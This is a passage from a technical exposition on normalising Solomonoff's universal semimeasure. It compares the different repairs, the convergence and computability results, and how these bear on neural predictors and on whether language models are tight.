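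Solomonoff normalisation conditions before each digit on there being one more digit, while the measure mixture conditions at the outset on the digits never ending. If we know from the start that the sequence is endless, we can apply Bayes' rule to that fact directly, and the answer is 4/5. Under Solomonoff normalisation, the program that prints a single 1 and stops still raises the probability of a first 1, although it cannot produce an endless sequence. After the 1 appears, this program's weight passes to the program for endless 1s, whose sequence ends up with probability 3/7.

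The prediction also depends on how many digits we read at a time. Suppose we read the same sequence two digits at a time and normalise over the four possible pairs. Only 00 and 11 have any weight, 1/2 and 1/8, so the first pair is 00 with probability 4/5. The first digit is then 0 with probability 4/5, where normalising digit by digit gave 4/7. Longer blocks bring the prediction for the first block closer to that of the measure mixture, and in this example two digits are enough to match it.

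This seems to favour the measure mixture, at least for data that we know to be endless. But the measure mixture can exclude programs that predict well, which is awkward. A program might use its coin flips to stop with probability one in a thousand before each digit. It is certain to stop eventually, so it contributes nothing to the measure mixture, however well it predicts the digits that it does print. It still contributes under Solomonoff normalisation. Excluding it is right if we think of programs as candidate sources of endless data, but if we think of them only as forecasters, it is harder to justify excluding one because it will stop in the distant future.

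### Solomonoff's case for normalising

Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, attributes the shortfall to codes that print part of the string and then keep calculating without printing anything else. He normalises immediately and acknowledges that there are "other possible methods of normalization". He prefers his own because it makes the ratio of the normalised weight to the original weight as large as possible for every $x$. A larger ratio gives a larger constant in the dominance inequality, and so a smaller upper bound on the total expected error.

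This claim about every $x$ can't be literally true. Any two probability measures give the strings of a given length the same total probability, so if one measure is larger on some of those strings, it must be smaller on others. In the example, Solomonoff normalisation multiplies the weight of the string 0 by 8/7, and the normalised measure mixture multiplies it by 8/5.

A weaker claim does hold, which is that Solomonoff normalisation gives the best guarantee that applies to all strings at once. In the example, $M(0)+M(1)$ is 7/8, but a measure's probabilities of a first 0 and a first 1 must sum to one, so no measure can raise both weights by a factor of more than 8/7. Solomonoff normalisation raises both by exactly this factor, and later steps never reduce it. The measure mixture has a lower minimum factor, because it multiplies the weight of the string 1 by only 8/15.

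The size of the guaranteed improvement depends on the machine. A factor of 8/7 lowers the limit on the total squared error by ½ ln(8/7), or about 0.07. If the machine had an even chance of printing nothing, the factor would be 2 and the reduction about 0.35. The improvement can be much larger for particular sources, and which repair works better depends on the source.

| True sequence | Error limit, no repair | Error limit, Solomonoff normalisation | Error limit, measure mixture |
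|---|---|---|---|
| 0s for ever | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 1s for ever | 1.04 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

These are upper limits, and the actual errors may rank differently. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* notes that normalising can speed up convergence or slow it down. Solomonoff's argument therefore supports his rule for someone who wants the best worst case, but does not show that it predicts better on any given source.

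Solomonoff may also have had a simpler motive. Campbell (2013), in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, repeats a remark by Li and Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, that Solomonoff "viewed the notion of measure as sacrosanct". When critics complained that the universal prior is incomputable and depends on the choice of machine, Solomonoff replied that both were "necessary features" of the theory. Campbell points out that Solomonoff did not defend the missing probability in the same way.

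Lattimore and colleagues agree that other normalisations are possible, but consider this one the most attractive, both philosophically and technically. They report that most researchers have nevertheless kept the unnormalised $M$ for technical convenience. The difference seldom matters to those researchers' theorems, but it does matter in the problem that Lattimore and colleagues study.

### The case for leaving M as it is

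Levin had little reason to normalise. According to Sterkenburg, he wanted to formalise complexity and randomness, and was less interested in prediction. The central quantity in that work is the negative logarithm of $M(x)$ or of one of its variants, which measures how much information $x$ contains. This quantity depends on the weight of the whole string, so the predictions for the next digit need not sum to one.

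Under Levin's definition, no probability was missing, because he and Zvonkin treated $M$ as a measure on finite and infinite sequences together. This amounts to the repair that adds a "stop". The other reading, in which $M$ is a defective measure on infinite sequences alone, appears in a 1977 paper by Levin and V'yugin.

Normalising would also take $M$ out of the class in which it is the largest member, up to a constant factor. If we run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one once it has printed $x$, we get lower bounds on $M(x)$ that never fall. Estimates of normalised predictions can fall. Suppose that, in our example, the program for endless 0s prints first. The estimated probability of a first 0 then starts at 1, falls to 2/3 when the program with a single 1 prints it, and falls to 4/7 when the program for endless 1s starts printing. *On Generalized Computable Universal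 Priors and their Convergence* accordingly finds $M$ more convenient for algorithmic questions and a true probability measure more convenient for stochastic ones.

Beyond these mathematical reasons, Campbell argues that a forecaster should also leave $M$ unnormalised. He imagines a black box that has fallen to Earth and stamps 0s and 1s on a tape, driven by some hidden process. The box may next stamp a 0, stamp a 1, or stop for good and leave the rest of the tape blank. A universal machine can do the same three things, so Campbell takes its probability of stopping as the predicted probability that the box will stop. Normalisation is appropriate only if we can rule out stopping beforehand, for instance because a trustworthy person has looked inside the box.

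Campbell's main argument against Solomonoff starts from Solomonoff's own justification for trusting the predictions, which is that $M_{\text{norm}}$ dominates every computable measure, and therefore the true source if that source is a computable measure. But if the box can stop, the source is a semimeasure, and the theorem for $M_{\text{norm}}$ no longer covers it.

The unnormalised $M$ does better here because it is a weighted sum of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and its loss at any string is the same weighted sum of their losses. If the true source has weight $w$ in the mixture, $M$ gives "stop after $x$" at least $w$ times the probability the source gives it, so $M$ dominates the source on endings as well as on digits. This depends on the mixture form. Wood and colleagues' altered semimeasure, the one with no loss at the first digit, still dominates on digits but gives probability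 zero to a box that never prints anything.

However, nobody can ever confirm a prediction that the box has stopped, because a box that has printed nothing for a million years may still be calculating. A forecaster can check the probability of a 0 against the digits that arrive, but can check the probability of a permanent stop only if the box signals that it has stopped, and that signal is then one more symbol to predict.

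Sterkenburg has a related objection to reading the gap as something like the probability that the universe ends. The usual argument for studying binary sequences is that we can encode any prediction problem as one. If so, we can encode an ending too. For example, we could write each 0 as 00 and each 1 as 01, and use 11, repeated forever, to mean that the data are over. The ending is then a pattern of digits with a probability like any other. But $M$ loses weight after every string, so some probability is still missing when we apply it to the encoded sequence, and the ending of the data cannot account for it.

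Sterkenburg is not satisfied with normalising either. A program can approach the values of $M_{\text{norm}}$ in the limit but cannot compute them, and he asks why someone who accepts such a measure should not mix all the measures of that kind. For a forecaster who wants only to predict every computable source, he points to a simpler mixture, of the computable measures alone. These measures all predict for ever, so no probability goes missing and the mixture does not need normalising. In the four-program example, it gives a first 0 probability 4/5, the same as the measure mixture. With a universal machine the two can differ, because the measure mixture also keeps the endless runs of machines that stop on some coin flips and continue on others.

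## What normalisation changes in prediction

The repairs disagree about the first digit, but a forecaster usually has a long run of data. If the data come from a computable measure, the repaired predictors and the unrepaired $M$ converge to the same predictions. This follows from Solomonoff's convergence theorem, whose proof uses only the facts that $M$ is a semimeasure and that it dominates the true source.

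### The convergence theorem

Let the true source μ be a computable measure, and let $w$ be a positive number such that $M(x)\ge w\,\mu(x)$ for every string $x$. For a mixture, $w$ can be the prior weight of μ. Suppose that after some string μ gives the next digits 0 and 1 the probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, which sum to one. $M$ gives them $q_0$ and $q_1$, so a share $g=1-q_0-q_1$ is missing. We can measure the error by the Hellinger distance,

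$$h=(\sqrt{q_0}-\sqrt{p_0})^2+(\sqrt{q_1}-\sqrt{p_1})^2,$$

which is zero when both predictions are exactly right. For a fair coin, predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 give an error of about 0.01. The theorem limits the expected total over an endless sequence:

$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}h_t\Big]\le \ln\frac1w.$$

*On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) gives the bound in this form for any countable mixture that includes the true source. Solomonoff's own bound, for squared errors, is half as large.

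The proof starts from dominance, which means that the ratio $\mu(x)/M(x)$ never exceeds $1/w$, so its logarithm never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$. By the ratio formula, $\mu(x)$ and $M(x)$ are both products of successive predictions. The logarithm is therefore the sum of $\ln(p/q)$ over the digits of $x$, where $p$ and $q$ are the true and predicted probabilities of each digit.

Next we compare each term with the error. For any positive $u$, $\ln u\le u-1$. Taking $u=\sqrt{q/p}$ gives $\ln(p/q)\ge 2-2\sqrt{q/p}$, and averaging over the two digits with their true probabilities gives

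$$p_0\ln\frac{p_0}{q_0}+p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{q_1}\ \ge\ 2-2\sqrt{p_0q_0}-2\sqrt{p_1q_1}\ =\ h+g.$$

The last step follows from multiplying out the squares in $h$. The expected sum of $h+g$ over all digits is at most $\ln(1/w)$. Because this bound is finite and the terms are non-negative, the sum is finite with probability one, and its terms then tend to zero. So with probability one the predictions converge to the true probabilities and the missing share tends to zero.

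If the true source has weight $2^{-100}$, Solomonoff's version limits the total squared error to 34.7, so the expected number of digits at which $M$'s probability of a 0 is off by 0.1 or more is at most 3,466. The theorem does not determine which digits these are, and they may come late. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, prove that the total error is also unlikely to far exceed its limit. The probability that the sum of the $h_t$ exceeds $\ln(1/w)$ by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-c/2}$, which for $c=20$ is about 1 in 22,000.

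The theorem concerns differences between probabilities, which can be small even when the ratio is large. In an example from the same paper, the source prints a 1 as its $n$-th digit with probability $1/(2n^3)$, so it prints 0s forever with probability 0.45. A program that prints $n-1$ zeros and then a 1 needs only a description of $n$. The shortest such description that marks its own end has length $K(n)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $n$, which is at most about $2\log_2 n$ digits. After $n-1$ zeros, the probability of a 1 under $M$ is therefore at least about $1/n^2$, up to a constant factor. Both probabilities tend to zero, but $M$ overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $n$. Normalising would not correct this, because the missing share already tends to zero on an endless run of 0s.

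### Why the repairs keep the bound

Solomonoff normalisation never lowers a weight, so $M_{\text{norm}}(x)\ge w\,\mu(x)$ and the theorem applies to $M_{\text{norm}}$ with the same $w$. When the data come from a computable measure, the missing shares have a finite sum with probability one. The product of all the rescaling factors is therefore finite, and in the long run $M_{\text{norm}}(x)$ is a fixed multiple of $M(x)$.

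The measure mixture $\overline M$ also keeps the bound. $\overline M(x)$ is the limit, as $n$ grows, of the total weight of all continuations of $x$ by $n$ symbols. Each continuation $xy$ has weight at least $w\,\mu(xy)$, and because $\mu$ is a measure, these lower bounds add up to $w\,\mu(x)$ for every $n$, so $\overline M(x)\ge w\,\mu(x)$. Normalising divides by the constant $\overline M(\epsilon)$, which is less than one, so it raises every value and the bound still holds.

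Dominance also gives a guarantee that holds on every sequence, whatever its source. Suppose a forecaster's penalty for each digit is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the digit that occurred. Sterkenburg shows that a mixture's total penalty exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is that predictor's weight. For a weight of $2^{-20}$, this is 20 bits, however long the sequence. Normalising $M$ step by step never increases the penalty, because it raises the probability of whatever digit occurs. The measure mixture can incur a larger total penalty than $M$ on some strings, but it keeps the same guarantee against every computable measure.

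### Levels of computability

The repairs differ in how closely a program can approximate them. Leike and Hutter classify the string weights and the predictions of each version separately.

| Version | Weight of a string | Prediction after a string |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | rising lower bounds | estimates that settle |
| Solomonoff normalisation | estimates that settle | estimates that settle |
| Measure mixture | falling upper bounds, given a halting oracle | estimates that settle, given a halting oracle |
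| Normalised measure mixture | estimates that settle, given a halting oracle | estimates that settle, given a halting oracle |

"Rising lower bounds" means lower semicomputable. "Estimates that settle" is the weaker property of being limit computable. The estimates approach the value but may move up and down on the way, and no one can tell how far off the latest one is. $M$'s predictions have only this weaker property, because each is a quotient of two weights whose lower bounds rise at different speeds. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever finishes. Without one, no program can produce estimates that settle on the values in the last two rows. (Leike and Hutter prove this for particular universal machines, not for all of them.)

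A quantity is fully computable if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy, and none of the four is. If $M$ were fully computable, a program could calculate its predictions and always print the less probable digit. The resulting sequence would be computable, so the weight $M$ gives to its beginnings would never fall below some fixed positive number. But each new digit would at least halve that weight, which is a contradiction.

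For prediction, Solomonoff normalisation is no harder to approximate than $M$ itself. The measure mixture is harder because it depends on whether programs print forever. For example, a program might print a 0 each time it finds another pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2). When estimating $M(000)$, we can count this program as soon as it has printed three 0s. For the measure mixture, we would have to know whether infinitely many such pairs exist, which nobody has proved. An oracle could tell us after each pair whether another one follows, but we would have to ask infinitely many times. Leike and Hutter's proof uses programs of this type, which begin a new search after each success.

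These levels also help answer Sterkenburg's question of why someone who accepts $M_{\text{norm}}$ should not also mix all the limit-computable measures. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* proves that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all the limit-computable measures. Such a mixture would therefore be harder to approximate than any measure in it. $M_{\text{norm}}$, by contrast, is limit computable and dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

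### A pattern in every second digit

So far the data have come from a computable source. Suppose instead that every even-numbered digit repeats the digit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, while the odd-numbered digits form some arbitrary uncomputable sequence. The convergence theorem does not cover this case, even though the pattern in the even-numbered digits is easy to learn. Lattimore and colleagues compare this problem to learning to classify images of letters. The images may arrive in an order that no program could generate, but each label still depends on its image in a regular way.

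Suppose a computable rule uses the digits so far to either predict the next one or abstain. If the rule predicts infinitely often and is always right when it does, then the probability that $M_{\text{norm}}$ assigns to the correct digit provably tends to one at the positions where the rule predicts.

The proof compares $M$ with $Q$, where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a universal self-delimiting machine, fed with coin flips, prints exactly $x$ and halts. If a program for $M$'s machine prints $x$ and then the wrong digit, another machine can run that program, check its output against the rule, and halt at the first violation. This second machine prints exactly $x$ and the wrong digit before halting, so $M(x\,\text{wrong})$ is at most a constant times $Q(x\,\text{wrong})$. Changing the last digit of a halting program's output changes its probability by at most a constant factor, so $M(x\,\text{wrong})$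 is also at most a constant times $Q(x\,\text{right})$. By a lemma of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, unpublished at the time, $Q(x)/M(x)$ tends to zero along every infinite sequence, so $M(x\,\text{wrong})$ becomes negligible compared with $M(x\,\text{right})$.

Lattimore and colleagues leave open how fast this happens, and whether it extends to rules that hold only with some probability, as when labels are right 99% of the time. The theorem therefore does not yet cover much of practical classification.

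The unnormalised $M$ also gives the wrong digit a probability that tends to zero. But the right digit's probability need not tend to one, because $M$ can keep leaving a non-negligible share of the probability unassigned. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues first construct strings after which $M$ leaves almost all the probability unassigned.

Choose a number $n$, start with the empty string $z$, and run the program that produces rising lower bounds on $M$. Whenever the bound on $M(z0)$ or $M(z1)$ goes above $2^{-n}$, extend $z$ with the other digit. Every extension leaves behind a weight of more than $2^{-n}$, so there can be fewer than $2^n$ of them. After the last extension, $M(z0)$ and $M(z1)$ are each at most $2^{-n}$. The string $z$ has much more weight, because a program containing $n$ can carry out this procedure, print the digits of $z$ as it finds them, and then run forever without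 printing anything else. So $M(z)$ is at least about $2^{-K(n)}$. For $n=50$, the two predictions after $z$ add up to at most about $2^{-37}$, apart from a constant factor.

Joining such strings for suitably increasing values of $n$ gives an infinite sequence on which the missing share comes arbitrarily close to one infinitely often. The last step is to write every digit twice. Any program that prints the first $n$ digits and then nothing more can be turned into one that prints the doubled digits up to, but not including, the last copy, and then nothing more. So at infinitely many places, $M$'s probability for the copy is below one by at least some fixed amount.

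Normalisation matters to a forecaster who has to state probabilities, but not to one who only names the likelier digit, since it preserves the ratio between the two digits' probabilities. Adding "stop" as an outcome doesn't fix the stated probabilities, because the forecaster would keep giving a substantial probability to the sequence ending even though it never does.

Leike and Hutter use the doubled sequence to prove that $M$'s predictions cannot be computably approximated from below. If they could, we could build a lower semicomputable semimeasure that predicts the odd-numbered digits as $M$ does and predicts with certainty that each even-numbered digit copies the one before it. $M$ would have to dominate this semimeasure, so the ratio of $M$ to it would have to stay above some positive constant. But on the doubled sequence, this ratio is the product of $M$'s probabilities for the copies.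 Infinitely many of these probabilities are below one by at least a fixed amount, so the product shrinks to zero.

### Individual random sequences

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions with total probability zero. We might hope that every exception is visibly unusual, like a fair coin that always lands heads. Martin-Löf randomness makes this idea precise. A sequence is random for μ if $M(x)$ is at most some fixed multiple of $\mu(x)$ for all its beginnings $x$, so no other explanation ever assigns the data more than a constant multiple of the probability that μ assigns. Data from μ are random in this sense with probability one.

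Hutter and Muchnik show that some universal semimeasures fail to converge on a random sequence, β. The $n$-th digit of β is 0 if the digits so far followed by a 0 have weight at most $2^{-n}$ under the universal semimeasure $M$, and 1 otherwise. The weight of the first $n$ digits under $M$ therefore never exceeds $2^{-n}$, their probability under a fair coin, so β is random with respect to a fair coin.

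If we read β as a binary fraction, a program can approach it from below. We can therefore define a lower semicomputable semimeasure ν that gives $x$ the probability that a run of coin flips begins with $x$ and forms a fraction smaller than β. If the digits so far agree with β and β's next digit is 0, any smaller fraction that starts with the same digits must also have a 0 there, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty.

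Hutter and Muchnik then mix 8/9 of ν with 1/9 of $M$. The mixture is still universal because it is at least $M/9$ everywhere. But at about a quarter of β's digits, where a 0 is followed by a 1, the mixture assigns the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a fair coin.

The missing probability does not cause this problem, since Solomonoff normalisation can only raise the 2/3. Using the measure mixture does not help either, because ν loses no weight after the empty string, so the same calculation gives at least 2/3.

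Choosing different hypotheses does help. Hutter and Muchnik prove that a mixture of only the computable measures converges on every random sequence. So does a lower semicomputable mixture they call $W$. Each hypothesis in $W$ is either a measure or something that behaves almost like one up to a certain length and gives every longer string weight zero. The imperfect hypotheses therefore drop out as the data grow. Unlike $M$, $W$ does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, and its weights fall much faster down the list of hypotheses. For the thousandth hypothesis, the bound on the expected total error is about 735, compared with about 14 plus a constant for $M$.

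Hutter and Muchnik leave open whether some other universal semimeasure converges on every random sequence. Dominance alone is not enough to decide this. Hutter shows why with mixtures of biased coins, using the mixture itself in place of $M$ to define randomness. Suppose the mixture contains only two coins, with chances 1/4 and 1/2 of a 1. A sequence with about 37% of 1s, evenly spread, fits both coins equally well to within a constant factor. It therefore counts as random for both, but the mixture's predictions cannot converge to both 1/4 and 1/2. This failure cannot occur if the mixture has a coin for every fraction between 0 and 1.

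### Predictions that sum to more than one

The proof of the convergence theorem still holds when the predictions sum to less than one, because $g$ is never negative for a semimeasure. If they summed to more than one, $g$ would be negative and the error $h$ could exceed the logarithmic term meant to bound it.

*Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* studies a natural predictor with this defect. The predictor replaces the sum over all programs with the weight $S(x)$ of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. This function dominates every computable measure. On a computable sequence, however, once enough digits have been seen, the shortest program for them also prints the next digit correctly. The ratio $S(xa)/S(x)$ is then 1 for the correct digit but still positive for the wrong one.

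Suppose a machine has a 64-digit code for printing 0s forever and, for every number $k$ from zero up to $2^{64}-3$, a 64-digit code for printing $k$ zeros and then 1s. After any such run of 0s, the shortest program that continues with a 0 and the shortest that continues with a 1 have the same length. So even after rescaling, the predictor gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each for about 18 billion billion digits of 0s. $M$ learns much faster because it counts all the programs that continue with a 0 against the single one that switches to 1s at that point.

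On random data, the failure can be permanent. Each $S(x)$ is a power of two, so after rescaling the only possible probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on, and their complements. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, none of these is within 0.06 of the correct probability. The predictions of $S$ and $M$ can therefore differ even though $S(x)$ stays within a constant factor of $M(x)$ on almost all data from a computable source.

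Rescaling does not restore the guarantee, because it can lower the weights of $S$ and so destroy dominance. The paper does prove a weaker result. If a function stays within fixed factors of $M$ on every string, its predictions for the wrong digit tend to zero on a computable sequence.

### Where the choice of repair matters

If a computable measure generates endless data, the choice of repair eventually stops mattering, but that may take a long time. Lattimore and colleagues' string $z$ is finite, and $z$ followed by 0s forever is a computable sequence. A forecaster who has just seen $z$ faces almost the whole gap, though it later disappears. This is consistent with the convergence theorem because the sequence has weight at most $2^{-n}$, so the theorem's upper bound on total prediction error is at least $n\ln 2$, or about 35 for $n=50$.

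If the data are uncomputable but contain a computable pattern, the choice of repair can affect predictions forever. Of the repairs considered here, only Solomonoff normalisation has been proved to learn the pattern. No repair has a comparable guarantee for the digits that follow no pattern, and predictions of those digits can depend permanently on the universal machine. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal predictors of Solomonoff's kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

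## Trained models as forecasters

When a neural network predicts the next symbol of a sequence, its last layer gives each possible symbol a score. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, so the predicted probabilities sum to one for any scores. Solomonoff normalisation also rescales at every step, but the network has no list of programs that could stop producing output. How it treats such programs depends on its training data.

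### Training on random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to train networks on the output of a universal machine. The networks are trained to predict the outputs of many random programs, symbol by symbol, under a logarithmic penalty. The Bayesian mixture over the programs has the lowest possible average penalty on such data, so a perfectly trained network would reproduce it.

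Running a universal machine on random input produces samples from $M$ itself, but some programs run forever and some outputs never end. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore gave each program at most 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells, and cut its output at 256 symbols. Many outputs are shorter than that, and they describe three ways to handle these, which correspond to the three repairs of $M$.

To see the correspondence in the four-program example, suppose we train a model on 800 outputs in exact proportion to the programs' weights, each cut at two digits. Of these outputs, 400 are 00, 200 are a single 1, 100 are 11 and 100 are empty.

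| Treatment of short outputs | Outputs used for the first digit | Learned probability of a first 0 | Matching repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the penalty where the output ends | 700 | 4/7 | Solomonoff normalisation |
| Discard the output | 500 | 4/5 | Normalised measure mixture |
| Fill the gap with a "stop" symbol | 800 | 1/2 | Added "stop" |

Grau-Moya and colleagues chose the first treatment. A program that falls silent trains the network on the symbols it has printed and has no effect after that. This avoids having to decide whether a program has really stopped, which 1,000 steps often cannot settle, since it might print another symbol at step 1,001. If they had used a "stop" symbol, the network would also have learned to predict endings that came only from the time limit. (For that version, they suggest ending the penalty early whenever the time limit is what cut the output short.)

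They trained several kinds of network, including transformers (the design behind most current language models) and LSTMs (which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward). One test used sources in which each digit's probability depends on a varying number of the digits just before it. The exact Bayesian mixture can be computed for these sources. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close.

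No such comparison is possible for the universal machine, because nobody can compute $M$. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead used an upper limit on its penalty, based on the program that had produced each output, with some redundant instructions removed. The machine has seven instructions, so each instruction in a program adds $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, to the limit, and a program of 20 instructions gives a limit of about 56 bits. All the networks had a lower average penalty than this limit, though they weren't given the programs. But the limit leaves out every other program with the same output, so $M$ might have a much lower penalty, and the result doesn't show how close the networks came to $M$.

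The networks were trained on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024, the transformers' predictions worsened rapidly after the 256th symbol, and their errors were often ten times those of the other networks. The LSTMs performed best. The training data were also mostly simple, since only about one random program in 5,000 printed anything without a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues later found a way to sample programs that raised that share from 0.02% to 2.5%, but had not yet retrained the networks with it.

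"Learning Universal Predictors" proves that the ideal predictor stays universal when programs are sampled from a different distribution, provided that this distribution is a computable measure that gives every finite program a positive probability and every single infinite input probability zero. Because the distribution must be a measure, its total weight cannot shrink as programs get longer. If a program of $n$ binary digits has weight $4^{-n}$ instead of $2^{-n}$, half the total weight disappears with each further digit. On fair coin flips, the resulting predictor then gives the next digit a probability below 1/3 infinitely often, although the correct value is 1/2.

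### Whether transformers approximate Solomonoff induction

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) make opposite claims in their titles. The first misstates the condition for a semimeasure as $\sum_x M(x)\le 1$ over all strings $x$. This bound holds for the probability of printing exactly $x$ and halting. But $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$, so an output of a million digits counts towards $M(x)$ for each of its million beginnings, and the sum is infinite.

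*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) finds no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff prediction. A transformer learns a finite set of operations on vectors, and the convergence theorem for Solomonoff prediction does not automatically apply to it.

A transformer's resources limit what it can represent. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) proves that a transformer can match the distribution of any Turing machine that makes random choices, if it has unlimited numerical precision and can write out intermediate steps that are later removed. According to *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), a restricted form of first-order logic can simulate every fixed-precision transformer language model. This logic is far weaker than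 a Turing machine and cannot express whether a string of arbitrary length contains an even number of 1s.

More resources would not make a computable network universal. Sterkenburg explains that for every computable predictor, there is a sequence in which each digit is the one the predictor gives lower probability, the same construction that showed $M$ is incomputable. The predictor has a loss of at least one bit on each digit of this sequence, while the program for the sequence would have no loss.

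*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee still holds when training is imperfect. Its mixture contains only measures, so no probability is missing and programs that eventually stop are excluded. Li and Teng assume that training leaves a network's expected total penalty η bits above the minimum.

Even a tiny η allows large errors on rare sources. Suppose a computable sequence has weight $2^{-20}$ and begins with a string $y$ that almost no other hypothesis fits, so the total weight of $y$ is also about $2^{-20}$. A modified predictor matches the ideal one, except that it predicts 1/2 for each of the $N$ digits after $y$ along this sequence. Each change adds at most one bit to the penalty when the data reach it, which happens with probability about $2^{-20}$, so the average penalty rises by at most about $N\times2^{-20}$ bits.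 With η = 0.01, $N$ can be about 10,000. The total squared error on this sequence is then about 2,600, while the ideal predictor's limit is 6.9.

The average over all sources, weighted by the prior, is much better. For η = 0.01, imperfect training adds at most 0.0035 to the average squared error. Averaging the worst-case bounds would not prove this. The bound for a source of weight $w$ contains the term η/w, which contributes η to the weighted average, and over infinitely many sources these contributions sum to infinity, as the urn's unit weights do.

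Li and Teng suggest that this difference helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks but badly on rare tasks. Their worst case is a predictor altered by hand, and they do not show that training produces one like it. As a remedy, they propose devoting a share λ of the training data to a neglected family of sources. The term η/w then becomes η/λ for the average error over that family. In the example, setting λ to 1% reduces this term from about 10,000 to 1, ignoring constant factors, provided training still gets within η of the new minimum.

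### Texts that never end

Language models normally have a symbol for the end of a text, unlike the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained. At each step, the probabilities of all the symbols, including this one, sum to one. The probabilities of all finished texts can still sum to less than one, because the model may never produce the end symbol.

Suppose that the chance of stopping at step $t$, if the text has not stopped before, is $1/(t+1)^2$. The chance that the text is still running after $T$ steps is

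$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)=\frac{T+2}{2(T+1)},$$

which approaches 1/2, so half the probability goes to texts that never end. If the chance of stopping is $1/(t+1)$ instead, the product is $1/(T+1)$, which approaches zero.

| Chance of stopping at step $t$ | Still running after 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | Never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | 0.545 | 0.5005 | 0.5 |
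| $1/(t+1)$ | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0 |

A text from the second model ends with probability one, though its average length is infinite. Conditioning the first model on the text ending gives the second model. In the first model, a text still running just before step $t$ has probability $1/(t+1)$ of ever ending. Dividing its probability of ending at step $t$, $1/(t+1)^2$, by this gives $1/(t+1)$, which is the second model's probability of ending at that step.

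*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) defines a language model as tight if the text it generates ends with probability one. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model stops at step $t$, given that it has not stopped earlier. The model is tight if and only if some $p_t$ equals 1 or the sum $p_1+p_2+\dots$ is infinite.

Since $1-p\le e^{-p}$, the chance of still running after $T$ steps is at most $e^{-(p_1+\dots+p_T)}$, which tends to zero if the sum of the $p_t$ is infinite. If the sum is finite, the chances of stopping from some step onwards add up to less than 1/2, so at least half of the texts that reach that step never end. Some texts reach it unless an earlier $p_t$ equals 1.

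A model can have a positive chance of stopping at every step and still have a positive probability of never stopping. Du and colleagues give the example of a small recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it reads each symbol. Its chance of stopping after $t$ symbols is $1/(e^t+1)$, and its finished texts have a total probability of only about 0.702.

Text generated by a transformer of fixed depth provably ends with probability one. However long the text is, the vectors that the transformer's layers produce stay within one bounded region, so softmax always gives the stop symbol at least some fixed positive probability. That minimum may be very small. If it is one in a billion, texts could still average a billion symbols. The proof also covers only the model's own probabilities, and many systems sample only from the most likely symbols. If this excludes the stop symbol often enough,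 texts may never end.

Later papers use the same condition. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) restates it as the requirement for a probability measure on finite strings. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for verifying language models, proves that if generation ends with probability one, the probabilities of all complete responses that extend an unfinished one add up to the probability of the unfinished one. A maximum length guarantees that generation ends, but it doesn't make a model more likely to stop by itself. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the first model in the table would reach the limit without stopping about half the time.

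The probability missing from $M$ at each step belongs to finite outputs, while the probability missing from a leaky language model belongs to infinite ones. Du and colleagues put finite and infinite texts into one probability space, as Levin and Zvonkin did. The chance of stopping after $x$ is then the probability that the text is exactly $x$, divided by the probability that it begins with $x$. For $M$, this is the semimeasure loss at $x$ divided by $M(x)$. The four-program example would not be tight as a language model, because 5/8 of its probability is on infinite outputs.

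### The cost under logarithmic scoring

Suppose a forecaster's predictions for 0 and 1 sum to 0.9, and the penalty is logarithmic as before, but with natural logarithms. Rescaling divides both predictions by 0.9, which lowers the penalty by $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105, whichever digit occurs. Over 100 such digits, the total penalty falls by about 10.5, so the rescaled forecaster gives the whole string about 38,000 times as much probability.

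The penalties along a string add up to the negative logarithm of its weight, so the total cost of $M$'s missing probability on $x$ is

$$\ln\frac{M_{\text{norm}}(x)}{M(x)}.$$

For the string 11 in the four-program example, leaving $M$ unnormalised adds $\ln(8/7)+\ln 3$, or 1.23, to the total penalty. If the data come from a computable measure of weight $w$, the expected total increase is at most $\ln(1/w)$. This is because $M$'s expected penalty exceeds the true source's by at most that amount, and normalising cannot bring it below the true source's. For a weight of $2^{-20}$, the limit is 13.9, however long the sequence. On the uncomputable sequence with every digit doubled, $M$ leaves a fixed share of the probability unassigned infinitely often, so the increase grows without limit.

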